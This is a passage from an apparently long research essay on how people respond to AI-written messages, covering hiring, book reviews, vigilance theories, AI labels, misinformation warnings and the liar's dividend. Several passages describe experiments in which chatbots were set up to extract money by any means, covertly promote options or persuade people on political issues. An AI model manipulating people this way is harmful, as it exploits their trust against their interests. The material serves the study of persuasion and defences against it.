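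Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to make everyone's work more alike and so care less about who does it. This could explain why employers give cover letters less weight, even if they don't distrust them. An employer who thinks any applicant with a chatbot can do the job has little reason to read letters closely, whoever wrote them. But this cannot fully explain what happened on Freelancer.com in 2023, because employers there gave more weight to reputation as they gave less to letters, so they still cared whom they hired.

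### Recruiters who cannot spot AI

Recruiters for salaried jobs also seem to discount cover letters for possible AI use, even though they cannot recognise it. *Labor market signals*, by Kian Abbas Nejad and colleagues, which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February 2026, reports two field experiments. In one, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote a cover letter to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who did not know about the two groups, marked the ChatGPT group's letters 0.22 standard deviations higher but were not detectably more willing to interview the writers.

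The gap between marks and interviews has a simpler cause than discounting. ChatGPT improved the openings and closings of the letters, but recruiters' interest in a candidate depended mostly on the passage about motivation and on how clear the letter was. Students also asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation passage, without much benefit. It removed 39% of grammatical errors but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The students used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so today's tools might well improve both the motivation passage and the letter's clarity.

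In the other experiment in *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked 401 recruiters to mark five letters each and gave them different information about ChatGPT. Some heard only that it had helped with a few of the letters. These recruiters correctly identified whether a letter involved ChatGPT in 49% of cases, no better than chance. The warning made no clear difference to the average marks they gave, probably because recruiters already believed that 61% of applicants use such tools.

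Other recruiters learned exactly which letters involved ChatGPT. They did not mark those letters down, but they gave higher marks to the best unaided letters and were more willing to interview the writers than were recruiters who had to guess. It seems that recruiters discounted all good letters a little unless they knew a person had written them without AI. If so, good writers already receive lower marks because other people use AI, and the usual warnings about AI will not change readers' judgments in an experiment, because those readers already discount good writing. However, only two letters in the study were both unaided and in the top third for quality, so the evidence is very limited. The recruiters also did the task for a fixed fee through an online survey platform and would never have to work with the people they chose.

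### Readers who suspect a book

Book buyers sometimes voice the same suspicion, but it seems to have little effect on what sells. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) draws on 1,577 Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories, from books about generative AI to gardening guides. Dibia looked for suspicion in the 863 reviews with one to three stars. A language model rated each review from 1 to 10 for how prominently the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted a rating of 5 or more as an accusation. Dibia also judged 50 of the reviews without seeing the model's ratings, and these judgments matched the ratings on 49.

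Only 38 of the 863 reviews (4.4%) made the accusation. Thirteen of them were among the 37 critical reviews of books about generative AI (35%), and the share was below 6% in every other category. These figures overstate how often readers complain about AI, because Dibia deliberately collected critical reviews that other customers had voted helpful.

Some of the accusations were certainly wrong. One reader complained that AI had generated most of a book from 2018, and another that a book from 2019 read like a copy from ChatGPT, which did not exist until 2022. Other reviewers had better evidence, such as AI-made pictures in a colouring book or an author who did not seem to exist. Readers now partly use "AI-generated" to mean badly written, and they use it more when AI is already on their minds. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13% of those for books about AI or machine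 learning also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% of those for books about history, self-help or gardening.

*The ChatGPT Millionaire* drew the most accusations. Nine of its 18 critical reviews said that AI had written it, yet it averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews and ranked second in its category. Across the sample, accused books ranked no worse than the others. But the sample would not include a book that suspicion had kept off the bestseller lists, so Dibia can say only that suspicion did no visible harm to books that were already selling. Dibia also cites a separate study of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction, in which books with a lot of detected AI text took top places from books without any. None of them disclosed the use of AI.

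An employer compares dozens of proposals before paying anyone, but a reader usually buys one book and becomes suspicious halfway through, after paying for it. Other buyers benefit from that suspicion only if they read the critical reviews, because it isn't apparent from the average star rating.

### Would voters adjust as employers did?

AI has made messages easier to write in many other channels too. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 50 kinds of message or submission that used to take effort, including letters to elected officials, contributions to open-source software, fundraising appeals and dating-app messages. There is much better evidence that the supply of messages has changed than that recipients respond differently. On cold emails, for example, he cites research showing that AI wrote 51% of spam by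 April 2025. One security company says that people click on AI-written phishing emails more than four times as often as on human-written ones, while according to a blog post, people open fewer AI-personalised sales emails than before. Narayanan warns that nobody has independently replicated the company's figure and that the blog's figures have no traceable source.

We therefore have to generalise from Freelancer.com to settings where nobody has measured as much, but Freelancer.com's employers have unusually good chances to learn. They lose money when they choose badly, and they usually see the finished work within days. Voters seldom lose money by believing a false political claim, and they seldom see the result so quickly. Donors are in between, because a misleading appeal costs them money but they rarely see what the charity did with it.

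Repeated dealings seem to matter less than one might expect. Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within a month, though most of them had no series of hires to learn from. But they saw an average of about 51 applications per job, all on the same screen, and anyone who reads fifty letters in a row can notice that they have started to sound alike. That may be why employers caught on, as Paul Graham did with founders' emails, while Zhu and Molnar's readers did not. The comparison is only suggestive, because these studies differ in many other ways. If it holds, a politician's staff should catch on to AI-written letters fairly soon, while a voter who talks to one chatbot in private has nothing to compare it with.

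Political messages also persuade people for a different reason than freelancers' proposals do. A proposal matters mainly as evidence about the person who sent it. Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that employers would pay for general writing quality, even before ChatGPT. Employers paid for tailoring, which showed that the worker had made an effort. But an argument about tax policy can convince a reader through its facts, which are just as true or false if a chatbot found them. Giving facts was also the approach that worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots. So a reader could stop admiring the effort behind such a message and still find it convincing.

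The kind of discounting seen in hiring should therefore spread most easily to messages that work by showing effort or sincerity. Examples include a letter to a member of parliament, which used to prove that a constituent cared enough to write it, and a thoughtful first message on a dating app. The person who receives a dating message may have many others to compare it with and will learn much more at the first meeting, although a fraudster can avoid that test by never agreeing to meet.

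Employers could also switch to better evidence, such as work histories. In the Tuck School of Business article, Galdin suggests that they could hire someone for the first 10% of a job before committing to the rest. Voters cannot test part of a trade policy before deciding whether to believe a claim about it. Even employers, who had their own money at stake and could see the results, were still paying extra for tailoring in 2024, more than a year after the site gave workers a button that produced it.

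## Is human vigilance fixed, or does it rise under attack?

Employers on Freelancer.com gave tailored proposals less weight within a month, but they had money at stake and dozens of proposals to compare. Psychologists disagree about how people treat messages when they have no money at stake and few messages to compare.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, defends truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie. Until then, people "correctly believe honest messages and are duped by lies", Levine (2021) writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*. This habit works well as long as most messages are honest. They usually are in daily life, where most people lie only a little and a small minority lies a great deal,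 according to *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews*.

The rival theory, epistemic vigilance, comes from the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues. They think people check messages constantly, mostly without noticing. People compare a claim with what they already believe, consider how competent and honest the source seems, and take more care when a mistake would harm them more. The theory contradicts a common academic view, described in Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, that links credulity to fast, effortless thinking.

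Lie-detection experiments seem to favour Levine. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, in which people judged statements with 54% accuracy, recognising 61% of truths and 47% of lies. They called about 57% of the statements true. On the measures used in the headline test, they discriminated very weakly between truths and lies (d′ about 0.20) and leaned slightly toward belief (c about −0.18).

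With news, by contrast, people err toward doubt. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 experimental articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news, and they made larger errors by doubting true news than by believing false news. So, as Sperber and Mercier would expect, people do not trust everything equally. But experimenters choose the headlines, and fact-checked falsehoods may be easier to reject than the falsehoods people usually meet.

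Suspicion also seems to depend more on circumstances than on personality. The three studies in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* found that people who generally trust others are no more likely to judge a statement true. A possible motive to lie matters more. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports an experiment with statements about sexual harassment, which most participants believed when they had no other information. Hearing that the speaker might have a motive to lie made them more doubtful, except when the statement was of high quality. Both theories can explain this result. It weakens the hope that suspicion of the sender will protect people from AI, which produces high-quality statements with very little effort.

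### What each theory predicts

The theories' predictions differ most when manipulation spreads. Suppose a reader can tell true messages from false ones only as well as the people in the lie-detection experiments. She believes every message if nothing makes her suspicious, but she judges them much more accurately if she knows how many are false and fully adjusts her trust to match.

| False messages per 100 | Mistakes if she never becomes suspicious | Mistakes if she adjusts fully |
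|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 46 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 |

She is so poor at telling true messages from false ones that, if she adjusts fully, she believes everything in a mostly honest channel and nothing in a mostly dishonest one. In the last row, her ten remaining mistakes come from rejecting all ten true messages.

Levine's truth-default theory allows for a reader to stop trusting messages, since more falsehoods give her more chances to catch one. Suppose she catches one false message in fifty. If she sees two false messages a week, she will stay trusting for about 25 weeks on average, and if she sees ten a week, for about five. The theory therefore suggests that trust lasts for a while and then ends suddenly, while vigilance theory suggests that it declines gradually, starting as soon as the share of false messages rises.

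Vigilance should also rise with the stakes. Suppose checking a message takes 50 pence worth of effort and exposes any falsehood, and believing a false message costs £10. Checking is then worthwhile once more than 5% of messages are false. If a false belief costs the person only a penny, as it might for a voter's belief about tariffs, checking isn't worth the effort even if every message is false.

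### Experiments that change how much is false

In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers Orchinik, Martel, Rand and Bhui tested whether people adjust to the mix of true and false headlines they see. They gave people news feeds of mainly true or mainly false headlines. People who saw mainly true headlines were more likely to believe a false one, and people who saw mainly false headlines were more likely to reject a true one. They also made these mistakes faster. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with financial incentives.

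The speed of the mistakes suggests that people's first hunches had changed. This fits the team's statistical model of the decisions, in which people started from an expectation about how much of the feed was true, then adjusted it for the particular headline. People's quick judgments can therefore become more suspicious. In his master's-level work on the same question, *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, Orchinik (2024) found that these expectations carry over into new settings. He also notes that most Americans' news is overwhelmingly true, so their trust may be a sensible habit that fails them when they meet something false.

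Any one of the headlines in a feed full of false ones could also trigger suspicion, so this result alone does not distinguish between the theories. An experiment with children gives better evidence of gradual adjustment. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd had 122 children aged four to seven hear statements of varying accuracy and then check a new claim. The more false statements the children had heard, the more evidence they gathered before deciding. They also became better at catching misinformation, which would not have happened if they had simply disbelieved more. However, the experiment used falsehoods that the children could recognise.

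Adults adjust too, though by much less than they should. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports three studies in which either 70% or 30% of the statements were true. The table shows the third study's results for statements participants had not seen before on topics they were likely to know about.

| Share of statements that were true | True statements judged true | False statements judged true | d′ | c |
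|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 29% | 1.42 | −0.16 |
| 30% | 76% | 19% | 1.57 | 0.08 |

The last two columns, calculated here from the group averages, show that people mainly became more doubtful, as Ben did, and improved only slightly at telling true from false. A person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set

c = ln(share false ÷ share true) ÷ d′

That gives −0.60 in the first row and 0.54 in the second, a difference of about 1.1. The participants' c differed by only 0.25, about a fifth of the ideal adjustment. The same fraction was 0.10 and 0.30 in the other two studies. Perhaps people would have tried harder with more at stake, since participants in the first study, where the adjustment was smallest, earned nothing for correct answers.

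### Repetition from a source people distrust

Simon and Altay argued that distrust can stop repetition from making a claim more believable. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, 2024) explains why it might. Suppose a source is three times as likely to make any particular true statement as any particular false one. Each time the source independently makes a claim, the odds that the claim is true triple. If a source favours false statements, repetition should make people more doubtful.

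In one experiment, 4,966 people first saw 16 headlines, of which either 12 or 4 were true. They then rated how much they believed 18 headlines, some of them repeats, on a 100-point scale. Repetition raised belief by 0.8 to 3.8 points, depending on whether the researchers counted true headlines, false headlines or both. The effect was 0.75 to 2.3 points smaller among people who had first seen mostly false headlines. A second experiment, with 2,484 people, used statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Trust in the speaker predicted the effect of repetition better than any other factor the researchers examined, including how plausible the statement was.

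In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found that repetition made advertising claims more believable whether people saw few adverts or many, even though people know that adverts exist to sell things. The effect disappeared when people concentrated on whether the claims were accurate. A dishonest environment may therefore protect people only if it leads them to think about accuracy, and filling a feed with adverts evidently does not.

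### When people know that AI is involved

Telling people that AI wrote a political argument mostly doesn't make it less persuasive, although it should if they distrusted AI as a source. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, who found that labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effects. It also cites Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues' finding that a biased AI writing assistant can shift people's attitudes even when they know about the bias. These results make sense if the messages persuade through facts and arguments, which a label gives readers no reason to reject.

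An AI label can make people more receptive to opposing arguments. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read the same message against a policy position they held, such as a case against vaccination if they supported it, and were told that either a person or AI had written it. Those who thought it came from AI were more open to the argument. In the later experiments, they were also more willing to share the message or look for more information, and they felt less hostile toward the other side.

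Tormala explains that people see AI as well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade them, whereas they expect a human opponent to be trying to win the argument. So these readers directed their vigilance at the human. Their view of AI is wrong when a campaign has told a chatbot to argue for its side, and it would be easy to exploit. That view might change if such campaigns were widely publicized, since an obvious motive to persuade is one of the things that make people suspicious.

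Consumers seem less favourable to AI when they choose between adverts. For the second study in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues showed 800 Americans two adverts for an invented phone, one made by people and one by AI. The AI advert received 59.1% of the choices. After choosing, participants guessed which advert AI had made, and 58.4% were right. Of those who guessed correctly, 50.3% had chosen the AI advert, compared with 71.5% of those who guessed wrong.

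People who recognised the AI advert chose it 50.3% of the time and the human one 49.7% of the time, so within this group the result was a tie. Meguellati and colleagues say that the AI adverts still outperformed the human ones after recognition, but they are comparing the 50.3% with the 40.9% that the human adverts won overall. The AI adverts' suspected origin seems to have cancelled out whatever advantage they had in design.

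The 21.2 points may also overstate how much recognition hurt the AI adverts, because people may have guessed that AI made whichever advert they had just rejected. AI adverts did not do worse where more people recognised them. In the group whose adverts stressed how popular the phone was, 75.5% identified the AI advert and 62.5% preferred it. In the group whose adverts pushed a limited-time offer, 31% identified the AI advert and 51.5% preferred it. Meguellati and colleagues suspect that shoppers know the limited-offer trick and resist it whoever wrote the advert. That kind of vigilance is useful against AI because it works even when people don't know that AI is involved.

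When people do rely on recognising AI, they can suspect the wrong messages. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 British adults read a real article from *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics, about protests in California. The article came with either the original agency photograph or a closely matching AI image. Readers could ask for the site's weekly newsletter and afterwards had to say, yes or no, whether AI had made the picture.

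| Picture | Readers who said AI made it | Readers who asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

When the picture had no label or credit, readers were about as likely to think AI had made the real photograph as the AI image. Many were probably guessing. On average, the AI image made no clear difference to newsletter requests. But among readers who were wrong about where their picture came from, those who saw the AI image were about 10 percentage points more likely to request the newsletter than those who saw the photograph, while among readers who were right, those who saw the AI image were about 10 points less likely to request it.

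Both gaps have the same explanation. Readers who were wrong about the AI image thought it was real, and readers who were wrong about the photograph thought it was AI, so in each comparison the group that believed its picture was real asked for the newsletter more often. The picture's actual origin made no difference once Adena and colleagues accounted for what readers believed. The site lost newsletter requests when readers took a real photograph for AI, but not when they took an AI image for real.

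As in the advertising study, the order of the questions leaves some doubt about cause and effect, since readers who disliked the article may have been quicker to call its picture fake. Adena and colleagues used the randomly assigned labels to address this. Labelling the AI image made readers more likely to say it was AI-generated, and crediting the photograph made them less likely to say so. The resulting estimate shows that believing a picture is AI-generated lowers people's opinion of the site, but it is too imprecise to show whether this belief also makes them less likely to want the newsletter. One reader who saw the label assumed that AI had written the whole article.

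### Whether training helps

Training can quickly raise people's resistance. Fan and colleagues built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training, first predicting the next word in a text, then imitating model answers, and finally learning to pick the responses that people prefer. The game also shows how a model can persuade with emotional appeals and personal details. In the experiment, 274 Americans either played the game or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means it could, and one recommended hotels while promoting certain options.

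Players had 42% lower odds than untrained people of doing what the chatbot wanted. If half of the untrained people had given in, for example, about 37% of players would have. The estimate is uncertain (p = 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold), and no real money changed hands. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

The game seems to have made players harder to persuade in general. Success rates fell for both the charity chatbot and the chatbot that simply wanted money. Among people who agreed to pay, players pledged more than untrained people to the charity ($72 against $62) and less to the other chatbot ($43 against $61). This hints at better judgement, but few people agreed to pay the other chatbot at all. It is also not clear why the game worked. It raised players' ratings of their own understanding of AI, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. Trust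 in AI fell by about the same amount among players and untrained people.

An older training game, *Bad News*, in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by using them, had similar limits. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a re-analysis of five experiments on this kind of training found that it made people more inclined to call posts false but no better at telling which ones were. The paper's own data led to much the same conclusion. Practice with examples looks more promising. *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* reports that such practice made people better at distinguishing true headlines from false ones, in the same way it helps them tell apart families of birds or painters' styles.

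How well people learn to judge messages probably depends on what they practise on. Levine argues that a speaker's manner usually reveals little about honesty, and that careful thought helps when the message contains real evidence. A polished style is an equally poor guide to whether an AI-written message is true, so readers would do better to check its facts. The best lesson may also depend on how much of the information people see is false. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* describes a study in which lessons that taught only scepticism or only trust worked best when half of the information was true, while a lesson that combined the two worked best when 75% was true.

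### Can people keep up?

People can change within minutes, as the headline experiments and LLMimic show. There is much less evidence about what happens over weeks of contact with persuasive AI. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues had 770 Italians talk with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Each participant discussed the same subject every week, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their original arguments and how far the chatbot had changed their views.

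Most people's answers stayed in about the same range from week to week, and those who began strongly convinced rarely became much less so. People who trusted AI more reported larger changes of opinion. Distrust may protect people, or people who like chatbots may also like to say they learned something from them. The paper's title overstates the findings, because the study had no group that went without the conversations. The study also did not measure vigilance, so the steady answers cannot show whether people became more guarded. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations, so those who distrusted chatbots most may have dropped out.

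A whole population becomes more vigilant only if most of its members have experiences that teach them to be, and those experiences are uneven. In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, Mercier says that committed partisans, who have already made up their minds, consume 80% to 90% of online misinformation. If so, the people who see the most falsehoods are also the least likely to want to reject them, while everyone else keeps learning from feeds that are mostly true. The ability to notice AI may also vary with age. In Meguellati and colleagues' experiment, 72% of participants under 25 identified the AI advert, compared with 49% of those aged 65 or over, although the younger group had only 32 people.

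Nothing in the large persuasion experiments suggests that the public has become harder for AI to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a slightly larger effect in their 2026 paper than they had for the best standard model in 2025. The models and methods changed between the two papers, so better persuasion could have hidden a small rise in resistance.

Adverts offer another rough comparison. In Meguellati and colleagues' first study, people chose one-line phone adverts by GPT-3.5, a model from the time of ChatGPT's launch, over human ones 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In the second, they chose complete adverts made with newer AI tools 59.1% of the time. The tasks differed, so we can't be sure that better models explain the whole gain, but here too the audience's vigilance did not stop AI from doing better.

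Even people who keep learning will fall behind if manipulation keeps spreading. Suppose the share of manipulative messages rises by 2 percentage points a month, and each month people correct a fifth of the error in their estimate of it. Their estimate will settle at 8 points below the true share for as long as the rise continues. If the share rises twice as fast, the gap will be 16 points. Manipulators profit from that gap, as the sellers of useless supplements did when readers underestimated how many such sellers there were.

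If people become more vigilant by noticing manipulation, better models may prevent this by making manipulation harder to notice. If 10% of messages are manipulative and people notice half of those, they notice five in every hundred messages. If the share then rises to 30% but people notice only one in ten of the manipulative messages, they notice three. Anyone who judged the danger by how many they noticed would conclude that it had fallen by 40%, even though the share of manipulative messages had tripled.

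## Does discounting make people doubt true information too?

People who become more doubtful may protect themselves from manipulation but also lose true beliefs. A reader who cannot tell honest messages from manipulative ones at all will doubt both equally, so if she stops believing half of the manipulative messages, she will also stop believing half of the honest ones.

Most people can tell the two apart a little, and signal detection theory gives the price they pay. If a reader has discrimination d′ and response bias c, then for a small further step toward disbelief

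share of true messages she stops believing ÷ share of false messages she stops believing = e^(d′ × c)

When c is zero, a reader who becomes slightly more doubtful loses one percentage point of belief in true headlines for each point she loses in false ones, however well she discriminates between them. This ratio rises as she becomes more doubtful. Ben, the reader who grew suspicious after a year of hearing about AI fakes, started at one to one. By the time his c had reached 0.77, any further doubt would have reduced his belief in true headlines by more than two percentage points for each point it reduced his belief in false ones. Over the whole year, he gave up belief in three true headlines to avoid believing two false ones. For someone who discriminates as poorly as the people in lie-detection experiments (d′ of about 0.20), the ratio stays near one to one almost regardless of how doubtful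 she is.

If wariness lowers people's belief in true and false messages equally, it helps them in a channel where most messages are false and harms them in one where nearly all are true. So the case against discounting depends on how much belief in true information people lose when they become warier, and on how much of what they read is false.

### Warnings that make people doubt real news

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested how a warning about AI affects people's judgement of news. In November 2023, the researchers divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. The first watched a two-minute video on how people can make fake political news with ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, using an invented story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes as an example. The second watched a video about AI art, and the third watched nothing. Everyone then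 looked at eight news items, four real and four made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

People who saw the disinformation video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than people who saw no video. If someone would otherwise have called 52% of the items fake, the video would raise that to about 56%. The effect was about the same for real items as for false ones. People could barely tell the two apart, whether they had seen the video (d′ of 0.14) or not (0.12). Most viewers said the video scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe".

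The evidence that viewers became more suspicious is fairly weak. The statistical model treated about 7,000 answers as independent, although each person gave eight, which makes the result look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues compared people instead of answers, the differences in response bias between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.117). They also found no clear difference between the two videos, so it is uncertain whether talk of danger matters or whether any reminder of what AI can do has the same effect. The evidence that the warning did not help people tell real from fake is stronger, because the experiment would have detected any large improvement. This is unsurprising, since the video gave no advice on how to spot a fake.

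Seeing a lot of false news may affect people differently from being warned about it. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,735 Americans in which the share of false headlines ranged from 17% to 83%. People who saw a higher share of false headlines trusted the news less afterwards, but they did not rate the headlines as less accurate. They were also no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones, though they became more overconfident in their ability to do so.

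This result is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Orchinik and colleagues, in which people who saw mainly false headlines rejected more of the true ones. Whatever explains the conflict, Altay and colleagues found that people's opinion of "the news" can fall while their judgments of particular headlines stay the same. Someone may tell a pollster that the media cannot be trusted and still believe most of what she reads, so surveys that show falling trust are poor evidence that people are discounting what they read.

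*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether efforts to fight misinformation reduce belief in true information. In 2022, the researchers showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of the misinformation problem. Each type had a standard version and one that the researchers had designed to do less harm. A control group got none of these. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false political claims.

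In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in false claims, and four of the six also lowered belief in true ones. The redesigned versions were mostly no better than the standard ones. Results were worse in Poland, where four versions lowered belief in true claims but only the two kinds of fact-check lowered belief in false ones. Poles who saw news coverage that discussed misinformation without saying how rare it is were worse at telling true claims from false ones than those who saw no such coverage. In Hong Kong, where the sample was younger, no effect was statistically significant.

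The American fact-checks did best, cutting belief in false claims by about 0.35 points on the rating scale. The version that named the politician or outlet responsible lowered belief in true claims by only 0.11 points, and Hoes and colleagues detected no drop for the version that concentrated on the claim itself. A fact-check gives people a reason to reject a particular claim, whereas news coverage of misinformation only makes them aware that false claims exist.

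All the American effects had disappeared a week later, so a single warning seems to do little lasting harm or good. But people hear about AI fakes many times, and an experiment this short can't show whether the doubt builds up with repetition.

People can also come to doubt accurate health news, which can be dangerous. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that short tips like those Facebook has used made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

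### What an AI label costs honest senders

Readers partly treat an "AI-generated" label as a sign that a message is false, even though it only indicates that AI wrote it. In the first of two experiments in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines. Half were true, and ChatGPT had written half of the true ones and half of the false ones. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered people's ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points overall, compared with 9.33 for labelling a false headline as false. The AI label's effect was about the same for true and false headlines, and similar for human-written headlines wrongly labelled as AI-generated.

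Without labels, readers rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as more accurate than the human ones, so they had no complaint about the writing. The second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, tested different explanations of the label. The label had no detectable effect when people learned that "AI-generated" meant AI had only polished a journalist's text or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label had as large a negative effect as it did with no explanation. So people who see an unexplained label seem to assume that no journalist was involved.

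AI labels on some headlines did not make people doubt the unlabelled ones or trust the news less. Doubt can therefore stay limited to the messages that prompted it. But an AI label is a poor guide to truth, so people doubt the wrong messages.

The loss of trust is larger for people who admit to using AI. *The transparency dilemma* reports 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, in which people consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's account of the research, reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Trust in investment firms fell by 18% when they disclosed AI use in their adverts, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still fell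 when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it. Even people who often used AI themselves had less trust in those who disclosed using it.

Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. This should encourage disclosure, but only if exposure is likely. Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust in a designer by 20 points, and being caught lowers it by 30. She will keep more trust on average by staying quiet unless the chance of being caught is above two thirds. Few readers can recognise AI text that reliably, so the designers who lose trust will mostly be those who disclose.

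Readers can trust a writer more when the writer uses AI without disclosing it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Other people, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the writers as more confident, better educated and much more informative when they had used it. In a later experiment with 8,798 readers, the more AI had distorted these impressions, the more readers trusted the writers who used it and the more its text persuaded them. A smaller study, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), found no detectable difference in trust between unlabelled posts that AI had altered and posts that people had written.

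### Suspicion where people and machines are mixed

Readers do not always distrust writing they believe is by AI. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with Airbnb host profiles. People distrusted hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect.

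A likely explanation is that guests can infer something about a host from her use of AI only when other hosts wrote their own profiles. In a mixed set, guests may conclude that a host who used AI was unwilling to make the effort.

Most of what people read today comes from places that mix human and AI writing. Around a quarter of web pages contain AI text, and Dibia points out that Amazon's bookshop is also mixed. Buyers there can't check who wrote a book, he notes, so they may suspect any title. Readers will wrongly suspect some human authors, as happened with the books in Dibia's sample that came out before ChatGPT existed. If the Replicant Effect still holds, this unfairness should be worst while AI writing is common but far from universal, and could then fade as readers come to expect AI everywhere. However, Jakesch and colleagues ran their experiments three years before ChatGPT's release,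 when hardly anyone had a settled view of machine writing.

### When the guilty call real evidence fake

Doubt about true information especially helps people whom that information would harm. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. A guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake because everyone knows that fakes are common.

Suppose 100 ministers each face a recording in which they seem to take a bribe, and all of them deny it. If voters know that 2% of such recordings are fake, they should be 98% sure of each minister's guilt. If 30% are fake, they should be only 70% sure. A voter who abandons a minister once she is 80% sure of guilt will abandon all 100 in the first case and none in the second. She learns nothing from the denials, because innocent and guilty ministers say the same thing, which is called pooling. In the second case,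 70 guilty ministers keep her vote, but so do 30 innocent ones, a benefit of her doubt that discussions of the liar's dividend tend to leave out.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then about invented responses from the politicians involved. Politicians who made the false claim won back some support and did better than those who apologised or said nothing. The claim worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed against video. It did not lower people's general trust in the media.

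Two kinds of denial worked for politicians. One suggested that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other rallied supporters by blaming political opponents for the story. Supporters may rally to a politician under attack whatever they believe about how common fakes are, so some of the gain would exist without AI. The rest depends on doubt and could grow as fakes spread.

Video probably protected the truth in these experiments because people still thought it was hard to fake. That belief has weakened. When Adena and colleagues showed readers a real photograph without a credit, nearly half thought AI had made it. Altay and Gilardi cite earlier research in which learning about deepfakes, AI-made videos that imitate real people, made viewers more likely to think that real videos were fake. AI may also reduce trust in ordinary video calls. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández,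 Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,000 people on AI tools that retouch a speaker's face, replace the background or put an avatar in the speaker's place. AI-mediated video lowered people's trust in one another and their confidence in their own judgements. A politician caught on camera in 2026 therefore probably has a better chance of avoiding blame by calling the video fake than Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found, though their experiments cannot show how much better.

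### How much false news would justify the doubt?

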